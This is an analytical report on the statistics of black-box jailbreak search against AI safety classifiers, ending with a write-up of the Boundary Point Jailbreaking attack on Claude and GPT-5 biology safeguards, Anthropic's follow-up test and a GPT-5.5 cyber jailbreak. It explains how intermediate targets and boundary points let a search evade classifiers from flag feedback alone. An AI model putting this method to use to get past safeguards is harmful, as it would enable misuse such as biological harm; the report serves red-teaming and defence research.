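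Levitt warns that even a staircase wastes many trials reaching the informative region near the threshold if the first guess is poor and the steps are small. The experimenter can always turn up the volume, but an attacker whose every query gets flagged has no similar way to adjust the difficulty of a harmful request. This is why intermediate targets, or easier versions of the final goal, are valuable.

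Adaptive exams apply the same principle to questions. After each answer, the software estimates the student's ability and picks the question that should reveal the most about that ability. In the Rasch model, this is the question for which the student's chance of a correct answer is closest to 50%. The best questions therefore change as ability changes. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) simulated a language model whose ability rose steadily over training, and the most informative questions at the end were very different from those at the start.

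*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) applied item response theory to six collections of safety tests. On one of them, 67 of 77 models gave safe responses more than 95% of the time, so their plain scores were nearly the same. A statistical model that accounted for each question's difficulty spread those 67 over a wide range of estimated safety. Choosing questions adaptively also made it possible to rank the models with at least 80% fewer questions on every collection where the adaptive ranking could match the full one closely enough.

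A boundary point is a test case so near the decision boundary that a small change in attack strength can change the verdict. In the logistic model, its difficulty is close to the attack's current strength, so $p$ is near 0.5 and a flag carries the most information. For a similar reason, HopSkipJump can estimate direction only near the boundary. Once the attack is much stronger, it passes the same case almost every time, so the attacker has to find harder cases.

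An adaptive exam depends on knowing how hard each question is. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) describes how to estimate this from earlier test runs, and Spagliardi and colleagues used answers from 29 to 82 models. An attacker has no such record for a new classifier and must use queries to learn which cases lie near the boundary.

### Repeated queries and different test cases

All these calculations treat each query as an independent test. Sending the same query again adds no information if the classifier has fixed weights and no randomness, because it computes the same score for the same text every time.

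Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two sources of random variation in test results:

$$\text{total variance} = \text{variance between questions} + \text{variance between repeated answers}.$$

Language models often give different answers to the same question, and Wang found that this usually causes more of the variation in test scores than the choice of questions does. On a coding test with 164 problems, a simple comparison of two models that each solve about half the problems can detect a difference only if it is at least 11 percentage points. Comparing the models problem by problem and averaging repeated answers lowers this to between 2 and 4 points. A deterministic classifier always gives the same answer to the same query, so averaging repeated answers doesn't help.

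Repeating a request can help when the classifier also reads the main model's reply, because the reply and the verdict may differ each time. The repeats then show how often that request gets through, but they give no information about other requests.

For a deterministic classifier, the pass rate is the share of cases in which an attack passes. Each case has its own threshold, and the attack passes if its strength exceeds that threshold. If the thresholds follow a logistic distribution centered on $d$, the pass rate follows the logistic curve. A gain of 0.2 in strength changes the verdict only on cases whose thresholds lie between the old strength and the new one. At a 50% pass rate, about one case in 20 falls in that range. At 0.1%, about one in 4,500 does.

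An attacker can compare two versions of an attack with fewer cases by trying both on the same ones. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, note that only discordant cases, on which the two versions get different results, contribute to the comparison. If the change never hurts, every discordant case favours the new version, and six are enough for a statistically significant result at the 5% level. To have an 80% chance of finding six, an attacker needs about 160 cases at a 50% pass rate and 36,000 at 0.1%. Pairing reduces the number of cases needed about tenfold at both rates, but an attacker still needs over 200 times as many at 0.1% as at 50%.

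Most changes to an attack help in some cases and hurt in others. Suppose a change gets an extra 12.5% of cases past the classifier but makes another 7.5% fail. The net gain is 5 percentage points, but detecting it takes about 620 paired cases because the losses obscure part of the gain.

The cases also have to differ in substance, because 25 paraphrases of one request tend to pass or fail together. Kaur uses a standard correction, dividing the number of cases by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of cases in each family and $\rho$ is the correlation within families. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 356,000 queries provide about as much information as 105,000 independent ones. Typical evaluations of language models report standard errors that are 40 to 60% too small, according to a finding by Messing cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting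 Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026).

### Choosing the best of many candidates

When a search tries many changes and keeps the one with the best score, that score overestimates the change's true strength on average, because luck may have helped it score best.

Suppose an attacker tests sixteen variants, each on its own 100 cases, and every variant has a true pass rate of 50%. Chance typically moves each measured rate by about 5 percentage points, and the highest of the sixteen averages about 59%, so the attacker records a false gain of about 9 points on average. If the true pass rate is 0.1% and each variant is tested on 1,000 cases, there is about a 75% chance that at least one of the sixteen gets three or more queries through, which makes it look at least three times as strong as it is.

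Hu and Tang describe this with a formula from animal breeding. If the true gains of the candidates have a standard deviation of $\tau$ and the measurement errors a standard deviation of $e$, the part of the winner's lead over the average candidate that is real is, on average,

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + e^2}.$$

If true gains have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point and measurement errors have a standard deviation of 5 points, on average only $1/26$, or about 4%, of a candidate's measured lead over the average candidate is real. A winner that looks 9 points better than the average candidate is then, on average, about a third of a point better.

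Using the same test items to choose an option and to score it can inflate the score. One study measured this effect in language models that rewrote their own instructions for ordinary tasks, such as sorting bank customers' questions and solving school mathematics problems. In each round the model proposed four new instructions, and the software kept the best one if it beat the current one on a small set of test items. After the first round, only 4 to 39% of the proposals were real improvements. With 16 test items, the final score on those items was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than accuracy on 600 items not used in the choice. With 256 test items, the difference was 1 to 5 points.

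These were not attacks on a classifier, but an attacker who keeps whatever scores best faces the same selection problem. Hu and Tang show that if every proposed change is slightly harmful and the noise is large enough, the software will sometimes accept one and record it as a gain. The logged scores then rise steadily while true performance falls. Proposing more candidates per round makes this more likely, since only one needs a lucky enough score.

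Reusing the same test cases also lets a version that won partly by luck keep its inflated score. Later candidates have to beat that score, so the search may reject real improvements. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. Their results fit this explanation, but they did not isolate lock-in as the cause.

#### Multiple comparisons

At a 5% significance level, one useless change in twenty will look like a real gain or loss. An attacker who tests 100 useless changes should expect about five such results, and the chance of at least one is over 99%. The simplest correction is to divide the significance level by the number of tests, here to 0.05%. Each test then needs about 2.4 times as many queries. In the worked example, that is about 3,700 queries per arm at a 50% pass rate and 848,000 at a 0.1% pass rate.

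#### Sequential tests

A tester can save queries by stopping as soon as the answer is clear, but repeatedly checking an ordinary significance test and stopping at the first significant result makes errors more likely. With ten evenly spaced checks at the 5% level, the risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist rises to about 19%.

In the 1940s, Abraham Wald developed tests that can stop early. After each result, the tester calculates how much more likely the data are if the gain is real than if it is not, and stops when this ratio is large or small enough. For an attack with a known 50% pass rate, Wald's method would take about 380 queries on average to confirm a gain of 0.2 and 270 to dismiss a change that did nothing. A one-sided test of fixed length with the same error rates would take 620. At a 0.1% pass rate, the averages are about 83,000 and 63,000, compared with 135,000. Stopping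 early saves roughly half the queries at both rates, which is far too little to make up for the low pass rate.

Other sequential tests work like a series of bets. Hu and Tang tried one called PACE, in which the tester starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets half of the current total on the new version in each discordant case. A win multiplies the total by 1.5, and a loss halves it. If the new version is no better, the bets are at best fair, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The tester can therefore check at any time and accept the change if the total reaches 20. This guarantee requires a single candidate chosen in advance and tested on fresh cases, so it fails if the tester first picks the best of several candidates on the same cases or reuses cases from round to round.

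#### Fresh held-out cases

The most direct way to correct an inflated score is to retest the winner on cases that were not used to choose it. Hu and Tang found that scoring the starting version and the current one on 64 such cases removed the average bias, although single estimates were still off by about 6 points. However, none of the stricter acceptance rules they tried consistently beat keeping the version that scored best over a whole run.

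A universal jailbreak has to work on requests it was not developed on, so an attacker who wants one needs held-out cases to test it. But a small held-out set can't reliably measure a low pass rate. If the pass rate is 0.1%, all the cases in a fresh set of 64 will be flagged 94% of the time. A set also stops being held out once the attacker uses its results to choose the next change.

### Where the logistic model fails

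The model gives each attack a single strength, but a change to the attack may help on some requests and hurt on others. Suppose the change adds 1 to the log-odds of passing for half the requests and subtracts 1 for the other half, so the average change in log-odds is zero. If every request originally passed 50% of the time, the two halves now pass 73% and 27% of the time, and the attacker sees no change in the average pass rate. If every request originally passed 0.1% of the time, the halves now pass 0.27% and 0.04% of the time, and the average rises to 0.15%, a relative gain of about 50%.

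An evaluation can give each attack several strength values, for example one for each kind of request. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) explains that Fisher information then becomes a matrix. A test case may reveal a lot about one strength and nothing about another, so the attacker needs data on all of them.

Test cases also differ in how sharply they separate strong attacks from weak ones. Spagliardi and colleagues rejected the one-strength, one-difficulty model for safety tests for this reason and added a discrimination value $a$ to each question:

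$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(s-d)}}, \qquad I(s) = a^2\, p(1-p).$$

A case with $a = 2$ is as informative at a 7% pass rate as one with $a = 1$ is at 50%, so the best test case is not always the one whose pass rate is closest to 50%.

Some verdicts depend little on the attack's strength. In hearing experiments, people sometimes answer "yes" by mistake or miss an obvious tone, so the real curve levels off above 0% and below 100%. Treutwein adjusts the curve for both kinds of error. A classifier might likewise let a small share of queries through for reasons unrelated to the attack, such as a garbled request that it fails to recognise as harmful. If this happens to 0.1% of queries and the attack itself would pass only 0.01% of the time, most of the passes the attacker sees are accidents, and each result carries about a tenth of the information that the plain model predicts.

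A gain on cases chosen to be informative may not carry over to the final goal. Such cases are unusual by design, and *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* warns that the pass rate on them need not match the rate on the full test. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates compare unlike quantities. An attacker can make the same mistake by testing two versions of an attack on different sets of requests, or by counting a pass after an edit has made the request less harmful.

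The Fisher formula is also an approximation that is most accurate with plenty of data. *Bayesian model-averaging stochastic item selection for adaptive testing* (2025) points out that it misjudges precision early in a test. If every case so far has been flagged, the best-fitting strength is minus infinity, and the formula gives no usable margin of error.

Finally, the model assumes that the classifier stays the same throughout the test. Levitt lists the equivalent assumption for listeners, whose hearing or attention may drift, and notes that a staircase can follow a gradual change. A long comparison between two attacks does not adjust for changes in the classifier if the attacker tests one version after the other. If the developer retrains the classifier between the two tests, the attacker could mistake the effect of the update for a difference in attack strength. Anthropic, for example,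 retrained its biology classifier in August 2026.

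## Splitting a hard target into intermediate targets

Suppose an attack gets a particular request past the classifier once in a million tries. The attacker would need about 356 million queries per version to detect the 0.2 gain in strength from the earlier worked example. Nearly every version of the attack gets the same result, so the results can't guide the search.

If the attack passes an easier, intermediate target 10% of the time, about 4,000 queries per version are enough to detect the same gain. This is useful only if improving on the easier target also brings the attacker closer to the real one.

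### A lock that can be tested in parts

A lock with six dials, each numbered 0 to 9, has a million possible combinations, and only one opens it. If the lock gives no other sign, each failed try rules out only one combination, so trying them one at a time takes about 500,000 tries on average.

Now suppose the lock clicks when the first dial is right, again when the first two are right, and so on. A person can find the first digit in at most ten tries, then leave that dial alone and move on to the next. The whole lock takes at most 60 tries, and 33 on average. A failed try can also rule out many more combinations, such as 100,000 when it shows that the first digit isn't 0.

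Even a few clicks make a large difference:

| The lock clicks after every | Most tries needed |
|---|---|
| six dials (only when it opens) | 1,000,000 |
| three dials | 2,000 |
| two dials | 300 |
| one dial | 60 |

The padding attack on encrypted messages relied on a lock of this kind, with one byte of the message in place of each dial.

### Multilevel splitting

Statisticians use the same idea to estimate the probability of rare events. Kahn and Harris described a version in 1951 for simulating particles passing through matter. *Multilevel Splitting for Estimating Rare Event Probabilities* (Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues, 1999) describes how the 1951 method splits a particle in two whenever it enters a more important region. Each copy gets half the original's weight and then moves independently.

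Suppose a shield has 20 layers and each layer stops half the particles that reach it, so about one particle in a million gets through. A plain simulation of 1,000 particles would almost certainly end with none on the far side. With splitting, about 500 particles pass the first layer and are each split in two to make 1,000, about 500 of those pass the second layer, and so on. Roughly 500 copies emerge, each with a weight of $1/2^{19}$. Dividing their total weight by the original 1,000 particles gives the correct estimate of about one in a million.

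Glasserman and colleagues proved that, for some simple kinds of process, it is most efficient to make enough copies that one of them, on average, reaches the next level. The simulation tends to die out with fewer copies and requires too much computation with more. If each particle in the example split into three, about 2.2 million copies would reach the last layer.

The mathematics rests on a chain of events $A_1, A_2, \dots, A_K$, each of which can happen only if the one before it has happened. The last one, $A_K$, is the rare event itself. Its probability is a product:

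$$P(A_K) = P(A_1) \times P(A_2 \mid A_1) \times \cdots \times P(A_K \mid A_{K-1}).$$

Each factor is the chance of reaching a level from the previous one. Even when the product is tiny, each factor can be large enough to estimate from a modest number of samples.

Au and Beck developed a related method, subset simulation, in 2001 to estimate how likely tall buildings and bridges are to fail in earthquakes. *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (Zuev, 2015) explains how it works. An engineer might simulate 1,000 random earthquakes and rank them by how far the building's roof moves. Probably none of them destroys the building, but the 100 that come closest define the first level. The software makes small random changes to those 100 earthquakes, rejecting any change that reduces the roof movement below that level, until it has 1,000 earthquakes again. It then ranks the new earthquakes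 to set the next level, and repeats the process until enough of them reach the roof movement that counts as failure.

### Six levels instead of one

The saving is easy to calculate for a one-in-a-million event with six levels, each with a 10% chance of success from the one before. Suppose each level gets $N = 1{,}000$ samples. The relative error of an estimate is its standard error divided by the true value. For a single level with probability $p$, the square of the relative error is

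$$\delta^2 = \frac{1-p}{Np} = \frac{0.9}{1{,}000 \times 0.1} = 0.009,$$

which means an error of about 9.5%. When the software multiplies six independent estimates of this kind, the relative error of the product is

$$\sqrt{(1+0.009)^6 - 1} \approx 0.235.$$

So 6,000 samples give an error of about 23.5%. Direct sampling, which counts how often the rare event occurs, would need about 18.1 million samples to be equally accurate, or about 3,000 times as many.

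The number of levels matters too. The next table divides the same 6,000 samples equally among different numbers of levels.

| Levels | Chance of passing each level | Samples per level | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 | 6,000 | 1,291% |
| 2 | 0.001 | 3,000 | 88.1% |
| 3 | 0.01 | 2,000 | 39.5% |
| 6 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 23.5% |
| 12 | 0.316 | 500 | 23.1% |
| 20 | 0.501 | 300 | 26.2% |
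| 60 | 0.794 | 100 | 41.0% |

If there are too few levels, passing each one is still a rare event, and if there are too many, each gets few samples and the errors build up. Across a wide range in between, the exact number hardly matters. This fits the usual advice on the chance of passing each level, which is 10% in Zuev and 10 to 30% in *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (2026).

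Finding one success takes far fewer tries than measuring how common success is. If each level takes ten tries on average and progress is never lost, reaching the sixth level takes about 60 tries, compared with a million by direct guessing.

#### What the calculation assumes

The 23.5% figure assumes that the samples within a level are independent, and that the estimates for different levels are too. It also assumes that the levels are fixed in advance and that the samples at each level are typical of all the cases that reach it.

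Real methods only approximate this. Subset simulation makes new cases by altering old ones, so they resemble each other, like paraphrases of one request, and carry less information than independent cases. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) also lists dependent samples as a drawback of the method. If the resemblance tripled the variance at every level, the error in the example would rise from 23.5% to about 42%. Direct sampling would still need 5.8 million samples to match that.

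Zuev's demonstration used 9,100 samples to estimate a probability of one in ten billion. The estimate was 1.58 in ten billion, which is 58% too high. The error would typically be around 31% with independent samples, but one run isn't enough to tell whether dependence between samples caused the larger error. Direct sampling with the same number of samples would almost certainly have given an estimate of zero.

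Choosing the levels during the run doesn't necessarily make the estimate worse. Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014) proved in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case* that the estimate is still right on average if the software can draw perfect new samples at each level. According to *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014), adaptive levels give estimates as accurate as those from the best possible fixed levels when the number of samples is large.

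### Rare failures in neural networks

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, used splitting to estimate how often a random input in a given range makes a neural network fail. For an image classifier, this is the chance that a small random change to a picture produces an adversarial example, as *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) explains. Earlier work on verification mostly checked whether any input in the range could make the network fail.

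They needed a score $s(x)$ for how close an input $x$ is to causing a failure. For the image classifier, they used the network's internal score for the most likely wrong label minus its score for the right one. The network fails when $s(x)$ is zero or higher. At −5 it still answers correctly, but it is closer to failing than at −10, so the software can use scores below zero as intermediate targets.

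In one experiment, a small network predicted whether two cars would collide. Formal verification had already shown that the network could violate 172 of the 500 properties researchers had specified for it. Direct sampling with ten billion random inputs missed eight of the rarest violations. Splitting, with 10,000 samples per level, found at least one violation of each of the 172 properties and no violations of the other 328.

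The method used more computation than the number of samples suggests. At every level, the software tried 1,000 small changes to each of the 10,000 samples to make them less alike, which could mean ten million runs of the network per level. Running time is a fairer comparison. A typical splitting run took about three seconds, and direct sampling took about three minutes.

Webb and colleagues also tested image classifiers, including one with about two million parameters. Splitting's estimates agreed with direct sampling wherever failures were common enough to check. For the larger classifier, each estimate took 5 to 15 minutes, compared with about an hour for direct sampling. The estimates for rarer failures varied little from run to run but could not be checked independently.

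Both this method and subset simulation rank cases by score. An attacker who learns only whether a query is flagged can't do that, so progress has to be measured by which targets the attacker has reached, as with the lock, where each click is also a yes-or-no answer. In 2026, Davies and colleagues applied the general idea of intermediate targets to language models guarded by classifiers.

### Curriculum learning

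Machine-learning researchers sometimes train a model on easy examples before harder ones. *Curriculum Learning* (Bengio, Louradour and colleagues, 2009) defines a curriculum as a sequence of training sets, or more generally of weightings of the examples. The early ones favour easy examples, and the variety of examples grows until the last one matches the data the model has to learn.

They compared this to continuation methods in mathematics, which look for the lowest point of a bumpy landscape by first smoothing out the bumps. The search finds the lowest point of the smooth version, then follows it as the bumps gradually return. This often leads to a lower point than starting on the original landscape, but it isn't guaranteed to find the lowest.

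In their main test with images, a network learned to distinguish rectangles, ellipses and triangles. The easy training set contained only squares, circles and equilateral triangles. The researchers varied how long the network trained on this set before switching to the full range of shapes, and repeated each setting from 20 random starting points. The network made the fewest errors on new images when it spent 128 of the 256 planned passes on the easy set.

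To test whether these networks did better only because they had seen more images, Bengio and colleagues trained another network on both sets mixed together from the start. It did significantly worse than the one with the best curriculum, which suggests that the order mattered.

A curriculum widens the set of examples as it goes, while splitting narrows the set of cases that count as a success. A network can learn the shapes without a curriculum, though less well, because it gets a gradient from every example, including the hard ones. But a search that gets the same answer to every query on the hard target can't make any progress without easier intermediate targets.

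### Conditions for a useful series

A series of intermediate targets works if each target is close enough to the next, progress on one carries over to the next, and the last target is the real goal. Any of these conditions can fail while the search appears to be going well.

#### Levels too far apart

For a fixed number of levels, the estimate is most accurate when every step is equally hard, according to *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* (2015). Suppose the six-level example had five easy steps, each with a 25% chance of success, and one hard step with a chance of about 0.1%. The overall probability would still be one in a million, but the relative error would rise from 23.5% to about 100%.

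There is also a 36% chance that all 1,000 samples fail at the hard step. *Fluctuations of Rare Event Simulation with Monte Carlo Splitting* (2022) explains that a run with fixed levels then stops and gives an estimate of zero. An attacker's search would stall in the same way. It would make steady progress through the easy levels, and then every query would be flagged.

The gap between the starting point and the first target matters as much as the gaps between later targets. If the attack can't reach even the easiest target, the others are useless, however well they are spaced.

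Software with access to scores avoids large gaps by setting each new level just beyond what it has already reached. But Webb and colleagues note that if the final target is impossible, the levels keep getting closer together without reaching it, so their software stops once the estimated probability falls below a chosen minimum. Progress on intermediate targets therefore doesn't prove that the final one can be reached.

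#### Progress that does not carry over

*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) tells a story about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches each have 1,000 parts. Whenever the telephone rings, the piece being assembled falls apart. Tempus assembles each watch in one go, so he loses all his work on it. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten units into a larger one, and joins ten of those into a watch, so he loses only the unit he is assembling.

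Simon estimated that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long per watch as Hora if there is a 1% chance of an interruption with each part. He counted only five parts of work for each unit Hora starts, but Hora finishes nine in ten units, and each finished unit takes ten parts. A full calculation gives about 2,000 times as long. Hora's advantage is large under either figure because interruptions don't undo the units he has finished. Similarly, a lock with clicks would lose most of its advantage if turning the second dial also moved the first.

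Lasting progress can also lead in the wrong direction. Glasserman and colleagues simulated customers passing through two queues in turn, and estimated the chance that the second queue would grow to 100 customers before the whole system emptied. They measured progress by the length of the second queue. When the second queue was the slower one, the estimate was within about 7% of the true value.

When the first queue was the slower one, the estimate was too low by a factor of 40. In that case, the second queue usually overflows because the first grows very long and then drains into it. But most of the computation went to situations where the second queue was half full and the first nearly empty, which seldom lead to an overflow. The run's own error estimate of 188% was far too small to cover the true value.

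A search guided by an intermediate target can fail in the same way. The easiest way to reach that target may not lead to the final goal, and the best route to the goal might show no improvement at first.

#### A last level that is not the real goal

Someone who can test only five of the six dials will soon find five correct digits, but the lock will still be closed. Similarly, splitting that ignores the sixth dial would estimate the chance of opening the lock at one in 100,000 instead of one in a million. More samples would make that estimate more precise but would not correct the error.

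Bengio and colleagues saw a version of this when they trained a network only on squares, circles and equilateral triangles. The network did poorly on the full range of shapes, although the same easy images helped when training then continued on the full range.

The final level may also match the formal definition of success but differ from what matters in practice. Webb and colleagues measured how often random changes make a network fail, but warn that this may be the wrong measure when someone is deliberately looking for a failure. Failures may be so rare among random inputs that the method reports none, but an attacker who searches differently needs to find only one.

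## What has been shown against deployed language models

On 17 February 2026, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that a search method called Boundary Point Jailbreaking (BPJ) had found universal jailbreaks for two deployed language models. AISI is a government body that has spent two years attacking the safeguards of leading AI companies so that the companies can improve them. BPJ uses intermediate targets and boundary points, and its only feedback is whether each query is flagged. It produces a string of text that a user adds to a harmful question to get it past the classifier.

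### The tests on Claude and GPT-5

According to AISI's announcement, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, the search succeeded against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. Davies and colleagues ran it against the biology safeguards in place on GPT-5 on 6 and 7 November 2025 and on Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 27 November. The same classifiers guarded Claude Opus 4.5, but they used Sonnet because it was faster and cheaper to query.

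The team then tried the finished jailbreaks on long, detailed questions about biological misuse that the search had not used. Anthropic supplied the questions for its own system. For GPT-5, the team wrote a slightly different set that clearly broke OpenAI's policies. Without the attack, the average score was 0% on both systems.

| Test | Queries to find the jailbreak | Cost of the search | Average score | Best score within 50 queries |
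|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers | 660,000 | $330 | 25.5% | 39.9% |
| The same, with further prompting | no further search | – | 68% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5's input classifier | 800,000 | $210 | 75.6% | 94.3% |

The scores measure how much technical detail the answers contain. Each question has a rubric listing specific details to look for in the answer. If a rubric listed ten equally important details and an answer included four, the answer would score 40%. So 68% is not the share of questions that Claude answered, and it doesn't measure how much the answers would help someone in a laboratory.

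"Further prompting" means simple ways of getting a fuller answer, such as asking again, so the increase from 25.5% to 68% probably reflects more complete answers rather than better evasion of the classifier.

The averages also leave out attempts that the classifier blocked or the main model refused. Davies and colleagues state this in the paper and show that the averages fall when they count the failures, but the announcement gives the same percentages without mentioning the exclusion. If half of all attempts had failed, for instance, an average of 68% would fall to 34%. An attacker can make up for failures by trying again, but this takes more queries and triggers more flags.

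The "best within 50" figures need similar care, because the researchers used the rubric to pick the best answer. Someone without the expertise to write the answer might not be able to tell which of several versions was best.

The table doesn't establish whether OpenAI's classifier was weaker, because the two tests used different questions and different main models. Anthropic's system also screened answers, while the OpenAI test concerned a classifier that reads only inputs. Without a score for an unguarded model, the comparison also can't show how much of the models' full ability the attacker recovered.

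The query counts show that the search made progress where a direct search would have stalled. In the earlier worked example, comparing two versions of an attack with a pass rate near 0.1% took 356,000 queries per version, or 712,000 in all. The entire search against Constitutional Classifiers used fewer queries than that single comparison, and each query cost about a twentieth of a cent.

Anthropic told AISI that it knew of no earlier fully automated black-box attack that had worked against Constitutional Classifiers. It also said that this attack would have met the standard for a universal jailbreak in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. OpenAI confirmed only that it knew of no earlier automated attack on GPT-5's input classifier that had succeeded without starting from a human-written one. Companies have little reason to exaggerate attacks on their own products,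 so these statements carry some weight. In their abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, Davies and colleagues keep the claim about Constitutional Classifiers but no longer mention GPT-5.

### How much the boundary points helped

The researchers used a much weaker target to measure how much boundary points contribute. They instructed GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, to answer "block" or "allow" to each request, and searched for a way to get five harmful questions past it. The search still used only the verdict, but the researchers also recorded the model's internal probabilities to plot progress afterwards.

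The search finished about five times faster on average with both intermediate targets and boundary points than with intermediate targets alone. The speedup ranged from three to eight times depending on the question, and finishing times varied less from run to run. A third method, which kept trying random text without learning from earlier attempts, never succeeded during the experiment.

The published runs against this small classifier took about 25,000 to 30,000 queries, less than a twentieth of the number needed against Constitutional Classifiers. Davies and colleagues did not publish the same comparison for the deployed systems because they chose not to share details of weaknesses in current safeguards. If the gain were similar there, a search with intermediate targets alone would have needed two to five million queries against Constitutional Classifiers. That would still have cost under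 $3,000, so the main benefit of boundary points to a real attacker may be fewer flags rather than lower fees.

Only test cases that some candidate attacks pass and others fail can affect the ranking. Davies and colleagues prove this for a fixed set of candidates, but the search still has to use queries to find such cases.

Their theory doesn't guarantee that the search will reach the real goal. It assumes that attacks which do better on the intermediate targets also tend to do better on the real one, and this assumption failed in the simulation of two queues. The authors call the assumption reasonable but don't prove it for any actual classifier. On GPT-4.1-nano, some runs stayed at one level of difficulty for long stretches before moving on. The best evidence that the assumption held for the deployed systems is that the search succeeded against them.

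More surprisingly, an attack developed on a single question also worked on others. The team periodically tested the best attack so far on all of HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. It got past the small classifier on more and more of them as the search went on, including requests on topics unrelated to the original question. Attacks on the two deployed systems also worked on a wide range of unseen questions. An attacker might therefore get a universal jailbreak without gathering a large and varied set of test requests. Davies and colleagues list the reason for this transfer as an open question.

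### What an ordinary user could do

The researchers had several advantages that an ordinary attacker would lack. The most important is that they developed and ran the attack on OpenAI and Anthropic accounts that were exempt from enforcement. AISI notes that repeated flags on a standard account would probably lead to a ban.

The paper doesn't give the number of flags, but if the classifier flagged half of the 660,000 queries and the provider closed an account after 100 flags, the attacker would use up 3,300 accounts. With a limit of 1,000 flags, it would be 330. Buying or faking that many accounts could easily cost more than the $330 in query fees, and the provider might link the accounts through payment details or similar queries.

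The query rate would also attract attention. If the whole search against GPT-5 ran on the two dates given for the test, it averaged at least 4.6 queries per second.

The dollar figures also leave out labour. AISI needed months of research to develop the method, and a researcher at a leading company then took several weeks to reproduce it, even with AISI's help. Anthropic's classifiers are meant to stop less skilled people, who have smaller query budgets and would struggle to build such a search. The result doesn't show that any of them could carry out the attack.

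The search also automated only the part of the attack that gets past the classifier. To stop Claude and GPT-5 themselves from refusing, Davies and colleagues used a simple jailbreak written by a person. They regard this as the easier part.

The tests show that automated software could find a weakness in the classifiers from flags alone, and that weakness doesn't depend on who owns the account. They do not show that someone with an ordinary account could complete the search, let alone for a few hundred dollars. Someone who obtained a finished jailbreak from a better-equipped attacker would set off few flags by using it, so a rule that bans people for repeated flags might not catch them. The researchers did not test this directly, because they ran their finished attacks on exempt accounts too.

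### Mitigations and a later test by Anthropic

AISI told the companies about the attack at least six weeks before publication. Both reproduced it with AISI's help and, according to the announcement, developed measures specifically against it. Neither AISI nor Davies and colleagues give figures for how well these measures work.

Anthropic shared some early findings about changes to the classifier itself. Probes, which read the main model's internal activations, might resist this kind of search better than classifiers that read only text. Training a classifier on successful attacks might help it recognise new ones, and switching at random between two similar classifiers might make both harder to beat. Davies and colleagues call these findings preliminary and had not tested their search on classifiers whose verdicts vary a lot from one query to the next.

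Three months later, Anthropic published its own test. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran BPJ against the company's deployed classifiers and obtained 135 attack strings from a single run. They used a randomly chosen string on each of 25 harmful biology requests and sent the requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The latest deployed classifier let through 92% to 100% of the exchanges, depending on the model.

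The 92% success rate comes from only 25 requests, 23 of which succeeded, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 74% to 99%. The measure counts any exchange the classifier did not block as a success, even if the main model declined the request. But most of the other 27 jailbreaks in the study had success rates close to zero on the same measure, so the classifier still worked against ordinary attacks.

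It is unclear which of the new measures, if any, this classifier included. The test evaluated each exchange separately, so it would not have shown the effect of bans or of monitoring across many queries. The result still suggests that by May 2026 Anthropic had not fixed the weakness in the classifier itself, at least against someone with the company's own knowledge and access. Zihan Wang ran the attack for this study and had also reproduced it for Davies and colleagues, so this is not an independent check. As of early October 2026, no outside group appears to have published a test of either company's mitigations.

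#### The quality of the answers

Zhu and colleagues mainly set out to measure the "jailbreak tax", the loss of accuracy that a jailbreak causes in the main model. Some developers might hope that an attack complicated enough to beat the classifier would also confuse the model. The disguised vocabularies that Anthropic tested earlier on Opus 4 did confuse that model.

Zhu and colleagues applied 28 jailbreaks to five sets of harmless multiple-choice biology questions and compared the models' accuracy with and without them. On average, Haiku 4.5, the weakest model tested, lost 33.1% of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort lost 7.7%. With BPJ alone, Opus 4.6 lost about 2%. The strongest disguises that also got past the classifier reduced the models' accuracy by about a third.

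On Sonnet 4.5, the strings that fooled the classifier most thoroughly did no more damage to the answers than weaker strings did. The authors suggest that the added text affects the classifier but leaves the question intact, so the main model can ignore it.

These results differ from the 25.5% average in AISI's test, probably because the two studies measured different things. Choosing the right answer to a harmless question is easier than writing several pages of specific technical detail, and a harmless question gives the main model no reason to refuse. The results also come from a single company's models. In a preliminary experiment on a longer task, a selection of the jailbreaks cut the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training by 40% on average. An attacker who wants the model to carry out a whole project may therefore lose more performance than the multiple-choice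 results suggest.

### Six hours of expert work

Experts can sometimes find a universal jailbreak faster than an automated search can. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that in 2026 AISI's experts took six hours to find one that bypassed the safeguards meant to stop OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from helping with cyberattacks. It worked on every malicious request OpenAI supplied for the test, including tasks in which the model acts over many steps.

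OpenAI changed the safeguards several times in response. The version AISI received had a configuration problem, so AISI could not confirm whether the final safeguards were effective. OpenAI's system card (safety report) for GPT-5.5 lists a conversation monitor and enforcement against individual users among the model's cyber safeguards, so a jailbreak that works in a test may not keep working for a member of the public.

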